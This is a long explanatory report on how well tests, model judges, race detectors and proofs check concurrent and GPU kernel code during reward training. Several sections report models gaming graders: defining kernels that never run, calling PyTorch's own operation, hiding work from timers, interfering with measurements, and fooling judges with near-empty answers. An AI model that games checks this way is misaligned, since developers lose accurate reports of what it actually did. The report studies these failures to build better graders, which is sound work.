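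Memory may have helped the models find some of the bugs. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 newer ones. Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model tested, found 15 of the 21 bugs by code review without being told the rule, including ten of the 12 that at least one model recalled and five of the nine that none did. Newer models also did better on those nine, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none and Claude Opus 4.5 only one.

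Fuzzing did so badly partly because the benchmark consists of bugs that fuzzers aren't good at finding. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the model-based tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, and only about a quarter of the bugs were the same. Further experiments put the share that both could find nearer 60%, which still leaves many that only one would catch.

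These results aren't about concurrency. A single input was enough to show each of the 21 bugs. The scoring compared the outputs of two versions, but with a race, the output can differ between two runs of the same version. The scores also don't show how often the methods would reject a correct program, because every program in the benchmark had a bug.

### False alarms

Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked models to fix programs without telling them whether anything was wrong. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs more often than they repaired faulty ones. In some runs, the model ended up repeatedly adding and removing the same changes. Asking a model to find bugs seems to bias it toward finding them, so a grader built on that request could fail many correct programs.

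Anthropic's larger bug hunt looks better. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. But those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the rest could be much lower. The model also judged severity poorly. Independent reviewers and maintainers kept only one of its eight "Critical" ratings, often because an attack needed access that the code alone didn't reveal. A grader that uses a model's severity score as the reward would inherit that error.

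Models also give different verdicts on the same code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a known OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time and Qwen3 32B judged the code robust. In another test, user input appeared to flow into a database query, but a later line discarded it. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 clearly identified the code as safe. Rerunning a judge doesn't help with a bug it misses every time, though newer models may do better.

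### Training a judge

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge code without running it. They started with 4,903 programming contest problems, had other models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and ran those solutions on tests. They used the results to make lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. The judge received a reward of 1 for picking that program and 0 otherwise.

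During training, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. The table shows how often the trained judges picked the correct program on new problems of the same kind, on lists whose wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, and on lists with deliberately misleading edits. These edits gave wrong programs features that judges tend to favor, and gave correct programs features that judges tend to disfavor. Random guessing would score about 32%.

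| Judge size (parameters) | Clearly wrong programs | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

Larger judges scored higher throughout, and longer reasoning also helped. Raising the largest judge's token limit during training from 4,096 to 16,384 increased its score on nearly correct programs from 54.6% to 66.8%. The largest judge also did well on code from stronger models than those in its training data, scoring 83.7% on lists whose incorrect programs were clearly wrong.

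The racy withdrawal is harder to judge than any program in these lists because it passes all the ordinary tests, so the method would label it correct and reward a judge for choosing it. A developer who wanted a judge for concurrent code would need labels from a schedule search, or pairs of programs in which someone had deliberately added a race to one. Picking one program from a list is also easier than grading a single program, because one program in the list is known to be correct, whereas a group of rollouts on a difficult locking task may contain no correct program.

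Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested the judges on fixed lists and did not use them to reward a code model. They acknowledge that the judges might give high scores to wrong programs if a model learned to exploit them.

### How often judges are wrong, and how

In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and failed 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. If a race shows up in one run in 10,000, ten ordinary runs will catch it about 0.1% of the time, so their J for distinguishing correct programs from racy ones is about 0.001. A judge as unreliable on locking as this one was on maths would still give a signal about 500 times as strong.

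This comparison assumes that the judge's errors are random, but they usually depend on the text the judge reads, which the model in training writes. In another study from the survey, Llama-3-70B approved responses with almost no content 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Exploitable false passes like these can make training collapse. When a model trained against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs turned into the same meaningless phrase.

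In one experiment, retraining the judge on known tricks cut the average number of false passes during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. But a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Code graders have an advantage here because they can first run ordinary tests, which reject an empty response before the judge sees it. A model might still learn more plausible tricks, such as adding a comment claiming that the lock protects both steps of the withdrawal. The grader could remove comments before the judge reads the program, but that would also remove true explanations that might help.

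Some judges err towards rejection instead. In one test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Overall accuracy is also a rough guide to whether a judge helps training. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

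Language models judging the same code tend to make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than using independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Sophisticated methods of combining the nine votes closed at most 11% of the gap between them and nine independent votes. If each judge misses a race 20% of the time and the grader accepts a program only when all of them approve, nine independent judges would let the race through about once in two million times, while two would let it through 4% of the time.

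### Judging code by strong models

Zhang, whose experiment with leaky Python tests was described earlier, also tested whether leading models could spot the false passes. The judges read programs that had passed the weak tests and scored them without running them. Zhang measured the chance that a judge would score a random correct program above a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. For programs written by two small models, GPT-5.6 reached 96% on both sets, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 90% and 89%. Ranking the programs by length alone gave 67% and 63%.

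The judges did much worse on programs written by leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 62% and 64% on their own programs. When Zhang had each model judge the other's programs, the scores were no better, and all four combinations fell between 59% and 64%. The code itself therefore seems hard to judge, although the test couldn't rule out that models are slightly worse at judging their own work. Zhang found no sign that the models were more lenient toward their own mistakes. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Pro that it had written the code made it, if anything, slightly harsher on its own false passes.

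This was an exploratory study of two models on short tasks. Most of the wrong programs had no correct counterpart from the same model on the same task, so even the low scores may partly reflect the judges' ability to recognise weakly tested tasks.

Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This makes sense because a strong model avoids the obvious mistakes, and a similar model would also overlook the ones it still makes. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the code model improves.

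### Rejecting a program and accepting it

Whether judging concurrent code is easier than writing it depends on the verdict. A reviewer can reject the faulty withdrawal after finding one schedule that makes it fail, and any harmless schedules tried first don't affect the verdict. To accept the repaired version, the reviewer has to rule out failure under every possible schedule, and overlooking one that fails makes the verdict wrong.

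A reviewer can use the lock invariant from the earlier proof to cover all the schedules in a few sentences instead of checking them one at a time, and a model can reason the same way. But each step has to be right. A model that wrongly treats locking each access separately as enough will also produce a fluent argument for the faulty version. If the same model wrote the program, that error may have caused the bug.

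Judging code can be harder than writing it. The writer can choose a design that is easy to get right, such as one lock for all the shared data, while the judge has to assess whatever design it receives. Many programmers could write a correct queue with a single lock, but far fewer could say with confidence whether someone else's lock-free queue is correct.

### A judge that has to show the failure

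A developer can use this difference by requiring the judge to support every rejection with a counterexample. For the withdrawal, the judge would supply the starting balance, the amounts, and the points where one thread should stop and the other continue. A controlled scheduler then runs the program with that schedule, and the grader rejects the program only if an assertion fails.

On the faulty version, the judge's schedule makes the bank pay out 160, and the program gets no reward. If the judge wrongly reports a bug in the repaired version, the second thread can't take the lock during the replay until the first has finished. No assertion fails, so the false report doesn't reduce the program's reward. Even if the judge were biased or easily confused, false fails could come only from errors elsewhere, such as a wrong assertion or a test that allows a negative withdrawal when the specification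 forbids it.

An acceptance is much weaker evidence, because it means only that the judge found no failure that the scheduler could reproduce. The program may be correct, or the judge may have missed a race. The judge may also have described a real race that the scheduler can't reproduce, such as one that depends on weak memory.

For such cases, a proof that the failure can happen could replace the replay. *Mizzle* (2026) develops an incorrectness logic for concurrent programs, which is a logic for proving that a program can go wrong. The aim is to certify that a model's bug report is real. This is especially useful for concurrency, where a real bug that needs a rare schedule can look just like a mistaken report.

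Suppose a judge finds a working counterexample for 60% of racy programs and never causes a false fail. Its J for correct and racy programs is then 0.6, and its detection rate is twice the 30% needed in the earlier invented example. But 60% is an average, and the judge might find every race when the lock and the balance are in the same file and almost none when they are in different files. A model in training could then earn more reward by spreading its code across files, which would lower the judge's detection rate.

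Random schedule search doesn't depend on how the code reads, so it could catch some races that the judge misses. The judge could suggest schedules with many precisely placed switches, which random search rarely finds. Groß's results on fuzzers and models suggest that combining the two would find more than either alone, although those results concern vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine.

Having a language model review the code would probably cost more than the search. If each review used 20,000 tokens at an assumed price of $1 per million, reviewing all 5.3 million rollouts in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example would cost about $106,000, compared with about $7,000 for the depth-2 search. An agent that made several attempts at each counterexample would cost several times more. A developer could save money by running the tests and a short search first, then using the judge only on programs that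 pass both.

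## What reward training has done for GPU and concurrent code

Several teams have used automatic rewards to train models on one kind of parallel program, the GPU kernel. Thousands of threads on a graphics processor run this function at once, each on its own part of the data. GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic in AI models, so faster ones save a lot of money, and a grader can measure their speed automatically. But these graders mostly judge correctness by comparing outputs, so they can miss races for the same reasons other tests do.

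### A missing barrier

A GPU groups its threads into blocks. Threads in the same block share a small, fast memory and can wait for each other at a barrier, which no thread passes until all have arrived. Threads in different blocks share only the slower global memory. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) explains that threads in different blocks can't wait for each other during an ordinary launch, so programmers split work that requires such waiting into several launches.

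Suppose two threads each need the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but their shared memory holds only two numbers at a time. Both run this code, where `me` is the thread's number, 0 or 1:

```
total = 0
for each pair in the list:
    shared[me] = pair[me]
    barrier
    total = total + shared[0] + shared[1]
    barrier
```

Each thread copies one number of the pair, waits for the other thread, and then adds both numbers. The second barrier stops a fast thread from copying the next pair while the slow one is still reading. Without it, thread 0 could add 1 and 2, go round the loop and replace the 1 with a 3 before thread 1 has read it. Thread 1 would then add 3 and 2, then 3 and 4, and get 12 instead of 10.

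*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same omission in a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines. Each block has 32 threads, and on a given GPU all 32 may finish reading before any of them writes. The kernel then passes every test, even though NVIDIA's instruction set doesn't guarantee that order. Testing with more random inputs doesn't help, because the error depends on timing. If the test matrix fits in shared memory all at once, the test can't reveal the error on any GPU, because no thread overwrites anything.

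Other races also need a particular input to appear. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) gives an example from a kernel that an AI system had optimised. The kernel reads entries from a cache and then clears them. If the input contains the same position twice, one block can clear an entry before another reads it, and the second block gets zeros. Test data without repeated positions never triggers the race.

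In one respect, kernels are easier to check than the bank withdrawal. If a kernel has no data races and doesn't use atomic operations whose order matters, its output for a given input is the same under every schedule. A grader that could rule out data races would then need only one run per input. LARK uses this shortcut in its proofs. It first shows that a kernel has no races, then treats the threads as if they ran one after another. The shortcut doesn't work for the faulty withdrawal, which goes wrong without a data race. Good graders for kernels may therefore not help much with programs that use locks.

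### Paying for speed

A typical grader runs the new kernel and a trusted reference, usually PyTorch's own version, on random inputs. It compares the outputs within a small tolerance, because a correct kernel may round differently. If they match, the grader measures how long each takes. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each attempt the reward

$$R = C + C \times \text{speedup}$$

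where C is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's, and counts only up to 3. A correct kernel that is as fast as the reference gets 2, and one that is twice as fast gets 3.

Like releasing a lock early, leaving out a barrier saves time, so the speed term can reward it. Suppose eight kernels in a group of 16 keep every barrier and run 1.5 times as fast as the reference, while the other eight drop a necessary barrier and run 1.6 times as fast. If the tests miss the race, the rewards are 2.5 and 2.6. The mean is 2.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so under the usual form of GRPO the racy kernels get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1. Without the speed term, all 16 would get the same reward and the group would give no training signal. Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the difference in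 advantage between the two kinds of kernel stays at about 0.1.

The grader can remove this incentive by catching a small share of the races. A racy kernel gets a reward of 0 when it is caught, so in this example racy kernels get less reward on average than correct ones once the grader catches more than 4% of them. If dropping the barrier raised the speedup from 1.5 to 2, the grader would have to catch about 17%.

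Other reward formulas change how much a faster kernel earns. *CUDA Agent* (2026) uses four fixed scores, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so a small speedup adds nothing unless it lifts the kernel to the next score. The paper reports that this worked much better than rewarding the speedup directly. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) rewards the logarithm of the speedup, up to a factor of 16, and only for kernels that pass every test. Under both formulas, a kernel with a race condition can still earn the speed reward if it passes the tests.

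*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses training examples that teach a model to remove unnecessary synchronisation, along with code reviews that teach it to notice missing synchronisation. The model has to learn which synchronisation is necessary, but the later reward reflects this only when a missing barrier changes a tested output.

Chatterjee and colleagues measured how requiring a safety proof affects the speed of GPU code, although they studied an agent that revises its code rather than a training run. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight rounds to speed up each of 11 PyTorch operations, and the researchers repeated this seven times under each of two rules. One rule kept the fastest kernel that passed the tests, and the other also required a proof of memory and thread safety. The final kernels were, on average, 99% as fast with the proof requirement as without it.

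Without that requirement, only 12 of the 77 runs ended with a kernel that the verifier could prove safe. Chatterjee and colleagues list integer overflows, misaligned reads, missing size checks and out-of-bounds array accesses as the faults, but don't mention removed barriers. Optimising for speed alone clearly wasn't enough to make kernels safe. But requiring safety barely slowed the kernels, so dropping synchronisation may have offered little gain on these tasks. A training run makes far more attempts and might find shortcuts that an agent doesn't find in eight rounds.

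### Gains from training

Much of this work uses KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs that models must rewrite as faster kernels. Two projects from 2025, Kevin and CUDA-L1, trained models on feedback from compiling, running and timing the kernels they wrote. Kevin let the model revise its code over several turns. According to Liu and colleagues, it had only 280 samples, taken from KernelBench.

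For *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 8,000 examples of GPT-5 writing and revising kernels. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per task and up to three turns per attempt. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), Tehrani, Emara and colleagues started with a much stronger model and selected sets of 100 and 1,000 training tasks from public PyTorch code. The table shows what reinforcement learning added in each case.

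| Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Correct and at least as fast as PyTorch | 8.8% | 46.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Correct and at least 1.2 times as fast | 5.6% | 20.0% |
| Tehrani and colleagues, GPT-5 | Correct | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| Tehrani and colleagues, GPT-5 | Faster than PyTorch's compiler | 14.8% | 21.8% |

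Liu and colleagues' figures come from KernelBench's second level, where each task combines several operations. The GPT-5 figures come from single attempts at an extended KernelBench with 264 tasks.

These are large gains, but compiled PyTorch is much harder to beat than uncompiled PyTorch. A 14-billion-parameter version of *Dr. Kernel* produced kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as uncompiled PyTorch in 25.6% of second-level attempts, but only 1.9% of attempts beat compiled PyTorch by that margin. The trained GPT-5's kernels ran at 0.81 times the compiler's speed on average, up from 0.73 before training. Tehrani and colleagues say this is partly because their reward put little weight on speed.

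Cheng and colleagues trained models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters to write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs and for those of their own company, Moore Threads. They report that the larger model outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on KernelBench in both correctness and speed.

All three projects count a kernel as correct if its outputs match on the tested inputs, so the gains may include kernels with rare races. That risk also depends on the language. *Dr. Kernel* and the trained GPT-5 write Triton, whose compiler places the barriers within a block, so the models have few chances to leave one out. MusaCoder writes CUDA and a similar language for Moore Threads GPUs, in which the programmer places the barriers.

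### Ways to avoid the work

Most of the false passes these teams describe come from models that avoid writing a useful kernel. In *Dr. Kernel*, one program defined a kernel to satisfy a simple text check but never called it. Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of false pass, including programs that called PyTorch's own operation, added a kernel that changed nothing, or ran a real kernel and ignored its result.

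Liu and colleagues' grader records which kernels run and rejects any program that runs none. Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. The check wouldn't catch a kernel that runs but does nothing useful, so Liu and colleagues also reward the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. That share was 0.014% in one program, where the model had replaced a trivial step and left the rest to PyTorch, and 86% in a better one.

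Tehrani and colleagues trace the code from its starting point to see whether it can reach a kernel, then have GPT-5 look for known tricks and anything else suspicious. Cheng and colleagues watch for forbidden PyTorch operations while the program runs and treat implausibly large speedups as failures.

In NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* benchmark, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. Nobody trained a model on the scores, but the agents could see how well they were doing. The benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of their submissions for gaming the grader. Some hid work from the timer, while others reused results from an earlier run or interfered with the measurement itself.

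A submission can hide work from the timer if the grader lacks proper synchronisation. A GPU can have several queues of work, and a timer that tracks only one may stop before the others have finished. Lin and colleagues made their grader wait for all the work and banned extra queues. The grader also changes the inputs between runs, checks that the timing functions are unaltered, runs each submission in a separate process, and uses a language model to inspect the code.

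None of the four projects describes a race detector or a safety proof among its main checks. Each grader runs a kernel several times, but on similar hardware those runs may well repeat the same harmless execution order. If a race does make a test fail, the penalty is clear in at least one project, MusaCoder, which gives a kernel −0.05 for failing one of ten random tests and at least 1 for passing them all.

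Some agents use a race detector without being trained on its output. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gives its agent NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer and prompts it to explain any race the tool reports. This may help the agent repair the current kernel, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Better checks for kernels

A training grader could use the same kind of tool. Chatterjee and colleagues compared KernelArmor with three detectors that look for races while a kernel runs. The test suite has 23 programs with deliberate races and four with none. In 14 of the 23, the race is between threads of a single kernel launch. The other nine involve several launches, several GPUs, or the main processor.

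| Tool | Races within one launch (of 14) | Other races (of 9) | False alarms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGUARD | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Compute Sanitizer | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperCollider | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| KernelArmor | 14 | 0 | 0 |

KernelArmor checks a kernel without running it. GPT-6 Astra writes annotations specifying which thread may use which memory and how this changes at each barrier, and the program verifier VerCors checks them. To make sure the model hasn't changed the kernel, the system removes the annotations and compares the remaining code with the original. SuperCollider found 20 of the 23 races in its test suite, which suggests that a race detector could be a practical first check for a training grader. However, the suite is small and may suit SuperCollider, since both come from the same paper.

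Vu and Tan's tool Racer runs kernels on algebraic symbols instead of numbers. It records which threads read or write each memory location between barriers, so it can report a conflict even if the order in which it runs the threads gives the right answer. Racer helped the researchers find 82 bugs, four of them data races, in 2,408 kernels from widely used libraries.

Vu and Tan judged that comparing outputs could expose at most 47 of the 82, even if a tester tried every possible input. Some of the others depend on timing or on what was already in memory, and some write outside the output being compared. In one case, the code adds a tiny constant where it should subtract it, and the error can be smaller than the tolerance for rounding. A tighter tolerance might catch that bug but would also reject some correct kernels.

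Proof tools have improved quickly on simple kernels. *ProofWright* (2025) proved memory safety and the absence of data races for 74% of 100 model-written kernels, at about three minutes each. KernelArmor raised this to 89% on the same kernels and found possible overflows in another ten. But on a newer collection of 740 programs with more advanced features, KernelArmor proved only 11.4% safe, reported a potential bug in 78.6%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

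Many of the bugs behind the 78.6% figure appear only with unusual inputs. Integer overflow was the main finding in 53.4% of the affected programs and misaligned memory access in 30.1%. The remaining sixth included races, null accesses and invalid pointers. One image-processing kernel multiplies an image's number by the number of channels in 32-bit arithmetic. With image number 65,536 and 32,768 channels, the product is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. A batch that large would take up more than 8 gigabytes even if every image had a single pixel. This is the same kind of error as the one with the customer slots. The developer has to decide whether the model should lose its reward for failing on such an input.

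LARK is meant to prove that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch reference. Language models write the proofs, and Lean, a proof assistant, checks them. Zhang and colleagues tried it on ten kernels from software that runs language models for users, verifying nine and finding a previously unknown data race in the tenth. Their proofs treat numbers as exact and don't rule out accesses outside the memory the surrounding program has allocated. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) also covers rounding, and reports kernels that pass ordinary tests but fail on wider inputs. *SentryWard* (2026) checks that kernels copying data in the background wait for each copy to finish.

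Using proofs as a reward would be expensive. If each of the 300 training steps in *Dr. Kernel* covered 16 tasks, the run produced up to 230,400 kernels. KernelArmor costs an average of $3.58 in model fees per program and took a median of 12 minutes per check in the speed experiment. Checking every kernel in such a run would cost about $825,000 and take about five years of machine time. Checking only the kernels that pass the tests and a race detector would cost less, but still far more than the few thousand dollars estimated earlier for a schedule search.

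A verifier can also steer a model away from good code that the verifier can't check. In early runs of the speed experiment, the agent wrongly assumed that KernelArmor couldn't handle NVIDIA's matrix library, so it stopped using the library. Its kernels were 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 19 to 21 times without the proof requirement. Adding a sentence to the prompt corrected the mistake. In training, a reward that counted every unfinished proof as a failure could teach a model the same avoidance, and a prompt would not fix it if the verifier really couldn't handle the library.

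### Does the skill carry over?

Weak rewards on concurrent tasks matter much less if the careful reasoning a model practises on checkable tasks carries over to code that uses locks and barriers.

There is some evidence that it does. GPT-5 passed 77% of CONCUR's problems on the first attempt, and the model that Ma and colleagues trained on Dafny proofs also improved in a language it hadn't trained on. General models can also find real concurrency flaws. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code that let one thread free data another was still using. The race LARK found and KernelArmor's 14 detections are more recent examples, although both systems used a proof tool for part of the work.

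The speed experiment suggests that models can write safer code than they normally do. When Chatterjee and colleagues asked for kernels that were safe on every accepted input and gave the model the verifier's findings, Claude Opus 4.8 ended all 77 runs with a verified kernel. Of the 341 checks in those runs, 243 succeeded. Without the request and the feedback, the same model rarely produced a kernel that the verifier could prove safe. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the request and the feedback, but the model evidently knew how to make most of the repairs. For example, it replaced 32-bit calculations with 64-bit ones and added a slower path for misaligned data.

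The same results are also evidence against carry-over. Claude Opus 4.8 is a strong general model, yet most of the kernels it wrote under ordinary testing had faults or lacked a proof. None of the faults showed up at the sizes in the benchmark, as we would expect if a model learns to satisfy the tests it usually gets. GPT-5 failed nearly a quarter of CONCUR's small, self-contained problems, and an AI system wrote the kernel that clears a cache entry too early.

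But people make these mistakes too. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in widely used libraries, and LARK found a race in widely used software. The human code that a model learns from will contain races, so a race in the model's own code doesn't show that reward training failed. The training could have reduced the number of races without removing them all. Short kernels are also poor evidence of how often an agent introduces a race when it edits a large program.

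A newer model usually differs from an older one in its pretraining data, size, human-written examples and length of reasoning, as well as in its reward training. Any of these could make it better at concurrency. Longer reasoning alone, for example, improved Venkatkrishna and colleagues' code judge. So when a newer model finds a race that an older one missed, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

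The kernel projects also show that the results of reward training depend heavily on what the model could do beforehand. When Tehrani and colleagues tried smaller Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, rewards soon stopped rising. They chose GPT-5 partly because it could already write Triton. Liu and colleagues did get large gains from a model with 8 billion parameters, but only after training it on examples from GPT-5.

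A cleaner experiment would compare one model before and after reward training on sequential tasks, with the same limit on reasoning. Both versions would write concurrent programs, and a schedule search and a race detector would score them. The researchers should measure what fraction of the programs that pass ordinary tests contain a race, because writing fewer broken programs could otherwise make a model appear better or worse at synchronisation. They should also check that both versions use threads to a similar extent.

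*Dr. Kernel* already has half of this design, since it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues have released their models and training environment, so running a race detector on kernels from both stages would take fairly little effort. That would measure the effect of reward training on kernels themselves, though, and Triton would hide most barrier mistakes. Testing carry-over requires training a model on ordinary sequential code and then having it write CUDA or use locks.

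### Choosing tasks that are easy to check

Developers often choose training tasks partly by how easy they are to check, which makes carry-over to code that is hard to check more important. The Chinese company Alibaba said that in training Qwen3-Coder, a 2025 model, it aimed for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. This fits Wei's claim that models improve fastest on verifiable tasks.

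For MusaCoder (2026), Cheng and colleagues filtered public code to remove programs that depended on outside state, had unstable control flow or were "difficult to verify". When a model wrote test inputs for the remaining programs, they kept only those for which PyTorch gave the same output every time. Tehrani and colleagues kept tasks that took PyTorch between 1 and 1,000 milliseconds, because shorter runs are hard to time accurately and longer ones slow training. Lin and colleagues dropped benchmark problems whose wording allowed agents to get high scores without writing a faster kernel.

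These choices are reasonable, and a test whose expected output keeps changing would reject correct programs. But the filter for stable outputs also removes tasks with more than one right answer. It would remove the bank withdrawal task, because either customer may get the money, even though a short assertion about payouts could grade it.

Missing barriers can still go undetected after filtering. Matrix multiplication, for example, stays in the training set because it has a stable reference output, but a model can still write a racy version that passes. The model therefore gets no practice on some concurrent tasks and trains on others with a grader that misses certain errors.

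If developers choose their evaluation tasks the same way, their scores won't reveal either gap. A developer could set aside some of the excluded tasks and run expensive checks only on those, since an evaluation needs far fewer programs than a training run. At KernelArmor's average cost, checking 1,000 CUDA programs would take about $3,600 in model fees.
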